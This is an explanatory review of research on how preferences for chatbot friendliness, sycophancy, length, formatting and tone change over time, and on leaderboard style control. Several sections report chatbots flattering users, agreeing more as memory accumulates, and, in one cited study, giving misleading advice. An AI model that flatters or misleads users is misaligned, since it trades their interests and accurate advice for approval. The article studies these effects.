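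A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers while the model is running:

steered state = original state + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To find v, Kirk and colleagues had language models generate roughly 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then used a computer to search for the vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added and the relationship-avoiding ones more likely when subtracted. They applied it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.

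The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model's usual behaviour unchanged. In a check with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the dose, and the replies stayed about equally coherent. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models. The median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at a dose of 0.28, so the typical chatbot that year was already on the friendly side of the scale.

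However, raising the vector's dose also made the model more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its friendly versions were probably more sycophantic too.

### Twenty conversations in four weeks

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each person talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version they got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on three scales: boring to engaging, dislike to like, and unhelpful to helpful.

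In the first session, people rated the friendly versions (positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones (negative doses). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the reserved ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people rating the reserved versions higher.

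People rated the friendly and reserved versions about equally helpful throughout the month (the gap averaged 0.22 points). The friendly versions therefore seem to have lost appeal because people tired of their manner. People are unlikely to have turned against them after noticing bad advice, as happened with the misleading chatbot in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop.

This is good evidence for a mild sweetness effect. The friendly versions still led on the last day, so the trial doesn't show people coming to prefer reserved chatbots. The analysis assumes that ratings change by the same amount at every session. If that continued, the lead would vanish after about 12 more conversations, but the decline might equally have levelled off. Because the comparison leaves out the unsteered model, it is weak evidence of how quickly people would tire of a chatbot that is only a bit friendlier than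 usual.

Even at the start, ratings peaked at the moderate friendliness dose of 0.5 and were lower at the full dose. Yu and Rau found a similar pattern for flattery. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine expresses too much feeling.

The appeal of personal conversations faded similarly. At first, people who talked about their own lives rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did. That lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, which implies that the policy debates were about a point and a half more engaging by the end. Over the whole month, the two kinds of conversation were about equally engaging, but people rated the personal ones 4.3 points less helpful.

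### How a shrinking lead can change the winner

Suppose a company has to choose between a friendly chatbot and a reserved one. The reserved one explains things more clearly, which gives it a constant 6-point advantage on the same scale. The 6 points are invented, but the advantage from friendliness follows the trial's figures.

| Session | Lead from friendliness | Reserved chatbot's other advantage (invented) | Overall |
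|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 6 | Friendly ahead by 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6 | Friendly ahead by 1.8 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 6 | Level |
| 20 | 4.2 | 6 | Reserved ahead by 1.8 |

The friendly chatbot would win a vote held after one conversation but lose to the reserved one after four weeks. This reversal would happen only if the reserved chatbot's other advantage were worth between about 4 and 11 points. The friendly chatbot would win both votes if that advantage were smaller, and the reserved one would win both if it were larger. One-off votes are therefore most likely to mislead when two models are fairly close, which is also when a leaderboard is most useful.

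Even in this example, the quick vote may still be right. Averaged over all 20 sessions, the friendly chatbot is ahead by about a point and a half, so someone who needed a chatbot for only a month would enjoy it more. The reserved one is better for someone who expects to use it for a year, provided the trend doesn't reverse.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but not always. For example, someone may keep reaching for a phone she no longer much enjoys looking at.

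Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of engagingness and likeability. They measured wanting by asking people every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Users of the friendly versions were sadder by 6 points out of 100. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the friendlier ones, while the feeling of being understood by the chatbot declined.

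After a month of use, people with a friendly version were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions a month later. Friendliness made no clear difference to their future intentions, so a single conversation doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high in this group as among people who had used it once. However, the researchers had not assigned people to these two groups at random. Users of friendly and reserved versions said goodbye about equally often.

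For 45% of people, ratings of liking and of sadness at parting both rose. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that friendliness caused one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a reserved one.

The evidence that liking faded is stronger than the evidence that wanting grew. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, and they could be sorry it was ending without craving it. The researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a large one. Participants were also paid to keep to a fixed schedule, so the researchers could not see how often they would have opened the chatbot on their own.

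Still, there was little sign that the attachment benefited people. The friendly versions improved mood slightly more than the reserved ones right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general well-being.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic chatbot after briefly trying three styles. The team also ran a longer trial, Study 4, which followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups each talked to one version of GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and a fourth used no chatbot.

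People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations, four a week, and chose each topic from a list of 16. The researchers based the topics on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or going without sleep, so that automatic approval could do some harm. The chatbot stored nothing between conversations.

The sycophantic version's advantage did not fade over the three weeks. Its users felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the other two versions. The feeling of being understood grew with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, but faster with the sycophantic one. Other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly, but the researchers describe the sycophantic version's advantage as consistent across sessions.

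People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though both groups spent about as much time with others. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice over that of friends and family, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

Social satisfaction may have fallen because other people began to compare less well with the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. That analysis can't establish the cause, because the researchers did not control how understood people felt. The fall in satisfaction is also small, and the researchers had preregistered it only as an exploratory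 measure. If it is real, ratings of the chatbot would not detect it, no matter when they were collected.

### Why one lead shrank and the other didn't

The results may differ because one chatbot appealed to users through friendliness and the other through agreement. A friendly persona's jokes and declarations of interest are much the same from one day to the next, whereas agreement may feel new with each dilemma because it is always about whatever the user has just said. However, the friendly versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial were probably more sycophantic too, and their lead still shrank, which weakens this explanation.

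The questions also differed. Kirk and colleagues found the decline when they asked how engaging the chatbot was, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about understanding, helpfulness and mood. A person can grow bored with a chatbot and still think it understands her. However, both trials asked people whether they felt understood, and the feeling declined over the month in the first trial but grew in the second, which differences in wording can't easily explain.

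Ibrahim and colleagues' trial was shorter, with 12 conversations instead of 20. At the rate they lost their lead, the friendly chatbots would still have been about 7 points ahead after 12 sessions. A trial that stopped there would have found a smaller effect and, with fewer people in each group, could have missed it.

The difference in topic is a less convincing explanation. All of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants discussed personal matters, whereas half of Kirk and colleagues' debated policy. But in that longer trial, personal conversations lost their appeal faster than political ones, so the appeal should have faded more in a trial with only personal conversations. The doubtful decisions on Ibrahim and colleagues' list may have been an exception, because people who are considering something unwise have a new reason to want approval each time.

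The comparison chatbots also differed. The reserved versions were deliberately cold, and people may get used to coldness in a way that they don't get used to neutral advice. With so many differences, the results don't prove that the appeal of flattery lasts while that of friendliness fades. Testing this would require one trial that varied both, with the same questions and schedule.

### Warmth outside the laboratory

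A much larger experiment found that a warm style's effect on use could grow over time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot service, to a chatbot with either a warm, empathetic persona or a neutral one for 18 days. The users were not paid to return.

A test that ended after one session would have missed most of the warm persona's effects. Users with this persona had 8.1% more sessions and exchanged 24.2% more messages with it. The effect on the number of sessions grew later in the period, although the effect on total time shrank. Among people whose opening message asked for a task, warmth made no clear difference in the first session, but they had 12.2% more sessions afterwards. The increase was 49.4% among those who had come to chat.

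The result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding, since Li and colleagues measured use and did not ask people whether they enjoyed it. People may have kept returning to something they enjoyed less, but the result is equally consistent with growing enjoyment. Users of the warm persona also created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports, so not all of the extra conversation was idle. The neutral persona was more concise, so length could explain part of the effect.

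Ratings can also rise with use whatever the chatbot's style. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions used personal information about the user and one did not. People's ratings of the chatbot's competence, its usefulness and how close they felt to it each rose by about 0.15 points a day, and the increases were similar with and without personalisation. A company that had tested only a personalised version might have attributed the increases to personalisation. The analysis covers only the roughly 90% of starters who finished all five days, so it leaves out anyone who quit out of disappointment.

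An exercise coach's empathy may make it less fun at first but still help people to keep going. In the small pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, people enjoyed the coach without empathy more. In the longer study that followed, people's intention to follow the chatbot's suggestions fell slightly as the days passed, but the empathetic version did better than the other at building that intention over time. The two studies measured different things, so this isn't a true reversal.

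### Length and formatting over time

No published trial seems to have randomly given people longer or shorter answers, or more or less formatting, and followed their ratings for weeks, so we don't know whether people tire of bullet points.

The closest evidence on length comes from an AI diary companion that 40 people used for four months. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) analysed 1,270 rated sessions from 29 of them. Sessions with longer replies got higher ratings, and length predicted satisfaction better than any other feature examined. The benefit was smaller when users brought up earlier conversations, apparently because long replies that ignored what they had said before irritated them.

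The researchers did not control the length of the replies, so good conversations may have led to longer replies, rather than longer replies making the conversations better. They also don't report whether the link weakened between the first month and the fourth, which a test of the sweetness effect would need. *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, an earlier study (2024) of role-playing chatbots, likewise found that reply length had the strongest link with whether users came back. In role-play, though, a longer reply contains more of the story, so the extra length isn't padding.

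Judgements of length can change after the event. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer asked some people 123 questions and others 46. Those who finished rated the two versions similarly at the end of the call, but in a later follow-up survey, far more people remembered the short version favourably. Sitting through a long call takes more effort than reading a wordy answer, but the result shows that an immediate rating can miss a difference that matters to people later.

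### Asking again later

The simplest alternative to a one-off vote is to ask the same person again once she has used the answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that does this. It prompts the user to rate a conversation after it ends. If the conversation was about a holiday, for example, and a related email such as a hotel booking arrives later, the extension shows the conversation again and prompts her for a new rating.

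Eight people used ChatGPT for two weeks and rated their trust in its answers twice, an average of about 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on an answer from ChatGPT, then found out that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine on the screen, found it confusing and turned to YouTube.

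The study had only eight participants, so it is a demonstration of the method. The fall in trust only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five qualities tested. Asking people whether they would now rate an answer differently may also encourage them to find fault. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more alert to the chatbot's habit of agreeing with her.

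Feedback from real conversations suggests the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations in which an AI risked weakening users' grip on reality, their own values or their control over their actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower when users appeared to have acted on the AI's words or adopted its values, and these users often expressed regret. The comparison isn't an experiment, and people who regret something are more likely to come back and complain than people who are content.

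Delayed ratings also have drawbacks. Many people never answer the second time, and those who do may have forgotten what they asked. Liang and colleagues avoided the wait by simulating the outcome. This is much faster, but the feedback is only as good as the simulation, which can't capture a customer growing bored over a month.

### Counting who comes back

Companies already know which users return, so they can measure retention without surveying them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), researchers gave groups of users different versions of a chatbot and tracked the share of each group that was still active over 30 days. The share fell steadily, but more slowly when a reward model helped to choose the replies. Random assignment makes this better evidence than the link between hearts and retention in Meta's data.

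Retention is less useful for judging individual answers, because a user who comes back on the tenth day has read dozens of replies and nothing shows which of them brought her back. Han and colleagues found hearts easier to predict from a model's answers, and they warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

A more basic objection is that people may come back because they want to, not because it does them good. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Only those who had wanted the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it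 at first. In a separate 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when they were personal conversations.

Greater willingness to return to a chatbot doesn't necessarily indicate a craving. Someone who expected it to be useless and found it decent has a good reason to try it again. Retention alone doesn't distinguish that person from someone who returns out of habit. A chatbot's success can also lower its retention, since a user who has resolved a quarrel with her sister may no longer need it.

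A product can retain more users than another without giving better advice. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot and another played word games, which don't give advice. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming.

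A better replacement for the one-off vote would combine these measures. Researchers could assign people to a style at random, ask every few days how much they enjoy it, check whether the advice worked and, at the end, let them try the alternative and choose. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues included that final choice, so it is unclear whether a month with a friendly or flattering chatbot changes how people would vote. Such trials are far too slow to rank every new model, but a developer could run one occasionally to learn how much of a feature's early advantage lasts, then give that feature less weight in the quick votes.

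The chatbot's own behaviour may also change during the trial. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models often agreed more when given this context. The largest increases came from memory profiles, the summaries that some chatbots keep about their users, which raised agreement by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users' requests change too. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people with a sycophantic chatbot increasingly used it to interpret themselves and their relationships over a three-week study, although the overall rise in such personal questions was no steeper than with balanced or challenging chatbots. To tell whether people have tired of a style, researchers therefore need to keep the conversations as well as the ratings, and check that the chatbot's behaviour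 hasn't changed since the first day.

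## What leaderboard votes show about length, format and tone

Few trials have followed people for weeks, but voting sites have collected hundreds of thousands of quick votes on ordinary AI answers. Nobody controls the style of these answers, so a longer one may win because voters like length, because it contains more useful information, or because a better model wrote it. Researchers try to separate these explanations with style control, which adjusts models' scores for differences in length and formatting. This can largely account for differences in model quality, but it can't separate the effect of useful detail from that of padding.

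### How style control works

The research group LMSYS, which ran Arena at the time, introduced the method there in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* starts by counting the tokens, headings, list items and bold passages in each answer.

Suppose answer A has 600 tokens and answer B has 300. The researchers divide the difference by the total:

relative difference = (600 − 300) / (600 + 300) = 0.33

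The length difference is relative because 20 extra tokens hardly change a 500-token answer but double the length of a 20-token one. The formula gives 0.02 for 520 tokens compared with 500, and 0.33 for 40 compared with 20.

They then standardise the relative differences, which puts length, headings, lists and bold type on a common scale. A standardised difference of 1 is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the differences vary from vote to vote. If the standard deviation for length were 0.33, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would be about twice as long. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Arena's method on their own voting site, and confirm in *RSI Arena* that Arena's published coefficients apply to differences standardised in this way.

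Finally, the researchers add a term for each feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)))

Each z is the standardised difference in one feature, and each c is a coefficient for how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A computer estimates the coefficients and the models' scores together, and can separate them because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model beats the same rival more often when its answer is longer, the length coefficient rises.

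Arena's coefficient for length was 0.249, so one standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of winning by exp(0.249), or 1.28. Between two otherwise equal answers, the longer one would win about 56% of the time instead of 50%. This advantage equals about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale (0.249 × 174). A model whose answers were typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would lose roughly that much under style control.

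### Arena's results from 2024

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate in an even match | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold type rose to 0.056. Longer answers tend to contain more of both, so without length in the regression, the formatting coefficients include part of length's effect.

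The correction changed some models' ranks a great deal:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The formatting correction moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than the length correction did, even though length had the larger coefficient. This can happen because how far a model moves also depends on how unusual its style is. Correcting for formatting alone also removes some of the effect of length. Where many models have similar scores, a change of a few points can move a model several places.

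GPT-4o mini fell further on hard questions, from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to share first place.

### What Arena adjusts for now

Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. That paper, written in October 2026, follows Arena in controlling for the same four features as in 2024. Tone and emojis, which Arena tested in 2025, don't appear to be part of the default.

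Arena doesn't apply the correction to every leaderboard. It returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The following month, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

Arena had been turning 10% of one-to-one chats into blind comparisons partway through, and in May 2026 it began counting the votes from them. Voters in these comparisons showed two further biases, favouring the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both.

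The preference for the same company looks like a first-impression effect, since people may have grown used to one style and found the other jarring. But they may also have chosen that company's model because they already liked its answers.

Arena has also started to measure what people do with AI work. Its leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval. A download is still an early sign, but it shows that someone wanted to keep the result.

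### How much length helps on other sites

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, runs a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown inside its own chat app. The app sometimes offers users a comparison between their current model and another, with both names hidden. Users can decline before they see either answer. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Ties presumably account for the rest.

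*RSI Arena* reports a similar result from a much smaller site, where visitors compared chatbots that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner.

Neither figure controls for which model wrote the answer. If better models also write longer answers, both figures will overstate the effect of length. It is therefore fairest to compare estimates that hold the models' strength constant.

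One such estimate comes from HUMAINE, an ongoing study by the recruitment site Prolific. By June 2026, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States had talked to pairs of unnamed models about whatever they liked. They compared the models in each pair on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, and picked an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses about 50,000 of these choices, using an AI judge to score features of the conversations such as verbosity.

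The table shows how often an answer would win an otherwise even match if it were one standard deviation longer than its rival or, for Prolific, one standard deviation more verbose.

| Votes | Measure | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | Relative difference in tokens | 56% |
| *RSI Arena*, first round | Relative difference in tokens | 54% |
| *RSI Arena*, second round | Relative difference in tokens | 60% |
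| Zilinskas and colleagues | Absolute difference in tokens | 52% |
| Prolific | Verbosity, as scored by AI | 49% |

The *RSI Arena* figures come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 59%. The French figure comes from a regression that also includes vocabulary and readability, which overlap with length.

Prolific's result probably differs because it measures something other than length. An AI judge asked about verbosity may not penalise a long answer that needs its length, so the score may reflect padding more than word count. Prolific concludes that length doesn't win, but its data better support the narrower claim that wordiness doesn't. Participants' comments fit this reading, since the models they praised as thorough were often the same ones they criticised for "walls of text".

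Extra length also helps less when the answers are already long. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This may be because voters want a complete answer and care less about anything beyond it. However, Zilinskas and colleagues measured the absolute difference in tokens, and an extra 200 tokens is a much larger proportion of a short answer, so part of the contrast may come from the choice of measure.

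Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined an older set of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic had gathered to train its early assistants. The chosen answers were only 16 characters longer on average, or about three words. But most pairs were nearly equal in length, so even judges who strongly preferred longer answers would have had little chance to show it. The average also doesn't show how often the longer answer won.

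### Which formatting voters prefer

In the French votes, bold type was more strongly linked to winning than any other formatting. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled only for formatting and for which model had written each answer, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. When they also controlled for length and language, the figure fell to 11%, equivalent to a win rate of about 53% in an otherwise even match, and lists no longer had a clear effect.

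*RSI Arena* gives a different order. In its first round of voting, lists had the largest coefficient (0.294), followed by bold type (0.223). In the second round, lists still mattered, but the coefficient for bold type was almost zero. Small samples explain some of this instability. The features also tend to appear together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. In the French data, the estimates for headings and lists each fell by about 60% when the researchers controlled for the other kinds of formatting. It's therefore safer to say that voters favour well-formatted answers than to say which kind of formatting they prefer.

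Voters' preference for formatting seems to depend on the task. In the French data, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold type helped with advice and summaries but had no clear effect in translations. These results rely on a rough sorting of questions by keyword, but they suggest that voters notice whether formatting suits the task. If so, their preference for formatting is partly a reasonable judgement of quality.

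In other cases, formatting has little to do with a model's ability. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text when Scale AI's app requested answers through OpenAI's API. Voters ranked them lower than they otherwise might have. Correcting for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Style control makes sense here because a developer could have fixed the layout with an instruction.

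The appeal of bold type, which readers see at a glance, was weaker in longer conversations. In the regression with all the features, one standard deviation more bold type went with 15.8% higher odds of winning after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. Vocabulary variety, which readers notice only by reading, was measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. Its association with winning hardly changed, with 16.2% higher odds after a single question and 13.7% after two or more.

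This is the closest that vote data come to showing a sweetness effect. The most visible feature loses most of its advantage, while one that voters have to read the answer to notice keeps most of it. But the researchers compared different conversations rather than following the same people over time, and voters who ask a second question may differ from those who don't.

### Enthusiasm, flattery and condescension

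In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to tone. It counted emojis and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each model's side of a conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
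| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Cheerful answers did better than neutral or negative ones, and emojis made almost no difference. These effects were all much smaller than the effect of length, which had a coefficient of 0.238 in the same regression. Adding tone and emojis to the correction lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7.

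The uncorrected win rates suggest a much larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. The researchers don't explain in the post how they scaled the tone labels, so the coefficients can't be converted exactly into win rates. Still, the difference between the corrected and uncorrected results suggests that much of the very positive answers' success came from other advantages, such as length or a stronger model.

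Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to requests such as "Roast me", where a polite reply would not give users what they asked for.

Some of the preference for cheerful answers may also be a preference for correct ones. The post's example of a negative tone is an answer to a puzzle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. The answer includes a remark that the user didn't need to say Sally is a girl, then wrongly concludes that she has seven sisters instead of one. Voters could have rejected it for the error rather than the tone. However, the post's example of a very negative tone is a correct answer, which says that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

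HUMAINE estimates the effect of flattery more directly. Its participants judged conversations about their own concerns, unlike the paid judges in the rewriting experiments, so any flattery was directed at them. Holding the models' strength constant, Prolific found that one standard deviation of extra sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.12, which is a win rate of about 53% in an even match. The same increase in how well the answer achieved the user's goal multiplied the odds by 1.28, or 56%. Answers that expressed a suitable level of confidence did slightly worse than their rivals (0.91, or 48%).

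The advantage for flattery is small but precisely estimated, and it stayed the same after Prolific accounted for how well the answer met the user's goal. The estimate relies on an AI judge's assessment of sycophancy, which may differ from what users would call flattery.

Without the adjustment for models' strength, the figure for sycophancy was 1.33, an effect more than twice as large. This difference makes more sense if the models that win often also score somewhat higher for sycophancy. Prolific attributes it to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose often, so if they did most of the flattering, flattery would look less successful in the unadjusted figures.

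For the blog post *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, micjm (2026) had an AI judge read the final messages from about 3,000 contests between coding agents and pick the more condescending message in each. Across 12 models, the more condescending ones tended to have higher leaderboard ratings (correlation 0.57, p = 0.052). Confidence showed no such link with ratings, which counts against the judge having mistaken confidence for condescension.

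This doesn't show that voters enjoy condescension, because more capable models might be more condescending and win for other reasons, as micjm acknowledges. Twelve models are too few to separate these explanations. The judge also had to pick one message as more condescending even when neither was. When it could answer "neither", it did so 95% of the time. A better test would be whether the more condescending message wins more often in matchups between the same two models.

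### Whether the correction improves the ranking

Style control may remove some real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is both longer and more likely to be correct.

Style control, which corrects scores for length and formatting, can penalise a model for useful explanation and doesn't remove the effect of flattery. Suppose a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals', which adds 43 points to its score. If 30 of those points come from useful explanation and 13 from padding, style control removes all 43 and underrates the model by 30. If another model gains 20 points by flattering its users, style control leaves those points in place because it doesn't measure flattery.

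Loading time shows how hard it is to decide what counts as style. Scale AI found that slower answers won more often. It suggests that voters may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, as some people did in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Showdown users could see both answers arriving, so visible slowness doesn't seem to have hurt. But some models are slow because they reason before answering, which can improve the answer. Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. Scale AI also found that reasoning helped on harder questions, so the correction probably removed some credit the model deserved.

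The French government's leaderboard now applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The corrected list looks far more sensible to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this is weak support for style control, because that expectation comes from other evaluations.

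To get better evidence, researchers compared the French rankings with tests that don't rely on votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and covered 38 of the models. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. This fell to 0.703 after correcting for formatting, and to 0.635 after correcting for formatting, length and language. The formatting correction also lowered agreement with each of the six other benchmarks used.

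None of the differences for formatting was statistically clear, so the correction may not have made the ranking worse. But there is no sign that it brought the ranking closer to the benchmarks, as it should have if style had been hiding the models' real ability. Benchmarks do miss much of what makes an answer useful, and the index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions, which seems right, because a large gap between them shows that a model's position depends on how readers regard its style.

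How much the correction matters also depends on the site. With the fullest correction, 36 of the 116 models on the French site moved by at least ten places. When Prolific removed the effects of sycophancy, verbosity and unjustified confidence from its own ranking, the corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. Some models still moved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from fifth to tenth. Prolific didn't remove the effect of formatting, so its result doesn't show that the French corrections were excessive.

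LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, which would better separate the effects of style from those of content. In the rewriting experiments, people disliked padding but strongly preferred clearer structure. This suggests that the two need different treatment, and that a correction that treats every extra list as a distortion probably goes too far.

### How much an overall ranking says about one person

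Individual votes are hard to predict, even from all these measurements. Prolific used the length, structure, tone and AI-judged quality of the conversations to predict which model a person would pick. Its best methods were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Showing both conversations to an AI judge, even with the person's own earlier reasoning, changed the accuracy by only about one percentage point. The French regression, which also included the identities of the competing models, reached 64%.

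The remaining third may be chance, or it may reflect things the researchers didn't measure, such as whether an answer suited the person's situation. Prolific says it would have to give people the same comparison twice to find out. A single factor explains 65% of the variation in people's ratings, and Prolific thinks it significant that this is close to the 66% limit. The match is more likely a coincidence, because the 65% is a share of variation and the 66% is a share of correct guesses.

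Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue in *Personalized Benchmarking* that an overall ranking reveals very little about what any one person would prefer. They calculated separate rankings for 115 of Arena's most active users in a 2023 collection of votes. With the Bradley-Terry model, these rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall one, which is close to no relationship.

Much of this disagreement is probably noise. Users asked an average of 59 questions each, and the collection covered 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. A model that won all six by chance would get an extreme score. When Gârbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it a little after each vote, the average correlation rose to 0.43. The votes were the same, so the near-zero result can't come from users' tastes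 alone. The researchers suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few votes it is also more sensitive to luck. They could test for this by splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two halves produce similar rankings.

HUMAINE suggests that people agree more than this about which answer is better. Knowing someone's profile and past choices barely helped Prolific predict their next choice. People differed more in how they decided. In about 42% of votes, the winning model was ahead on nearly every quality. In 41%, the choice depended on only some of the qualities, and in 17% the person picked one model despite preferring the other in at least one respect. People tended to make the same kind of decision again.

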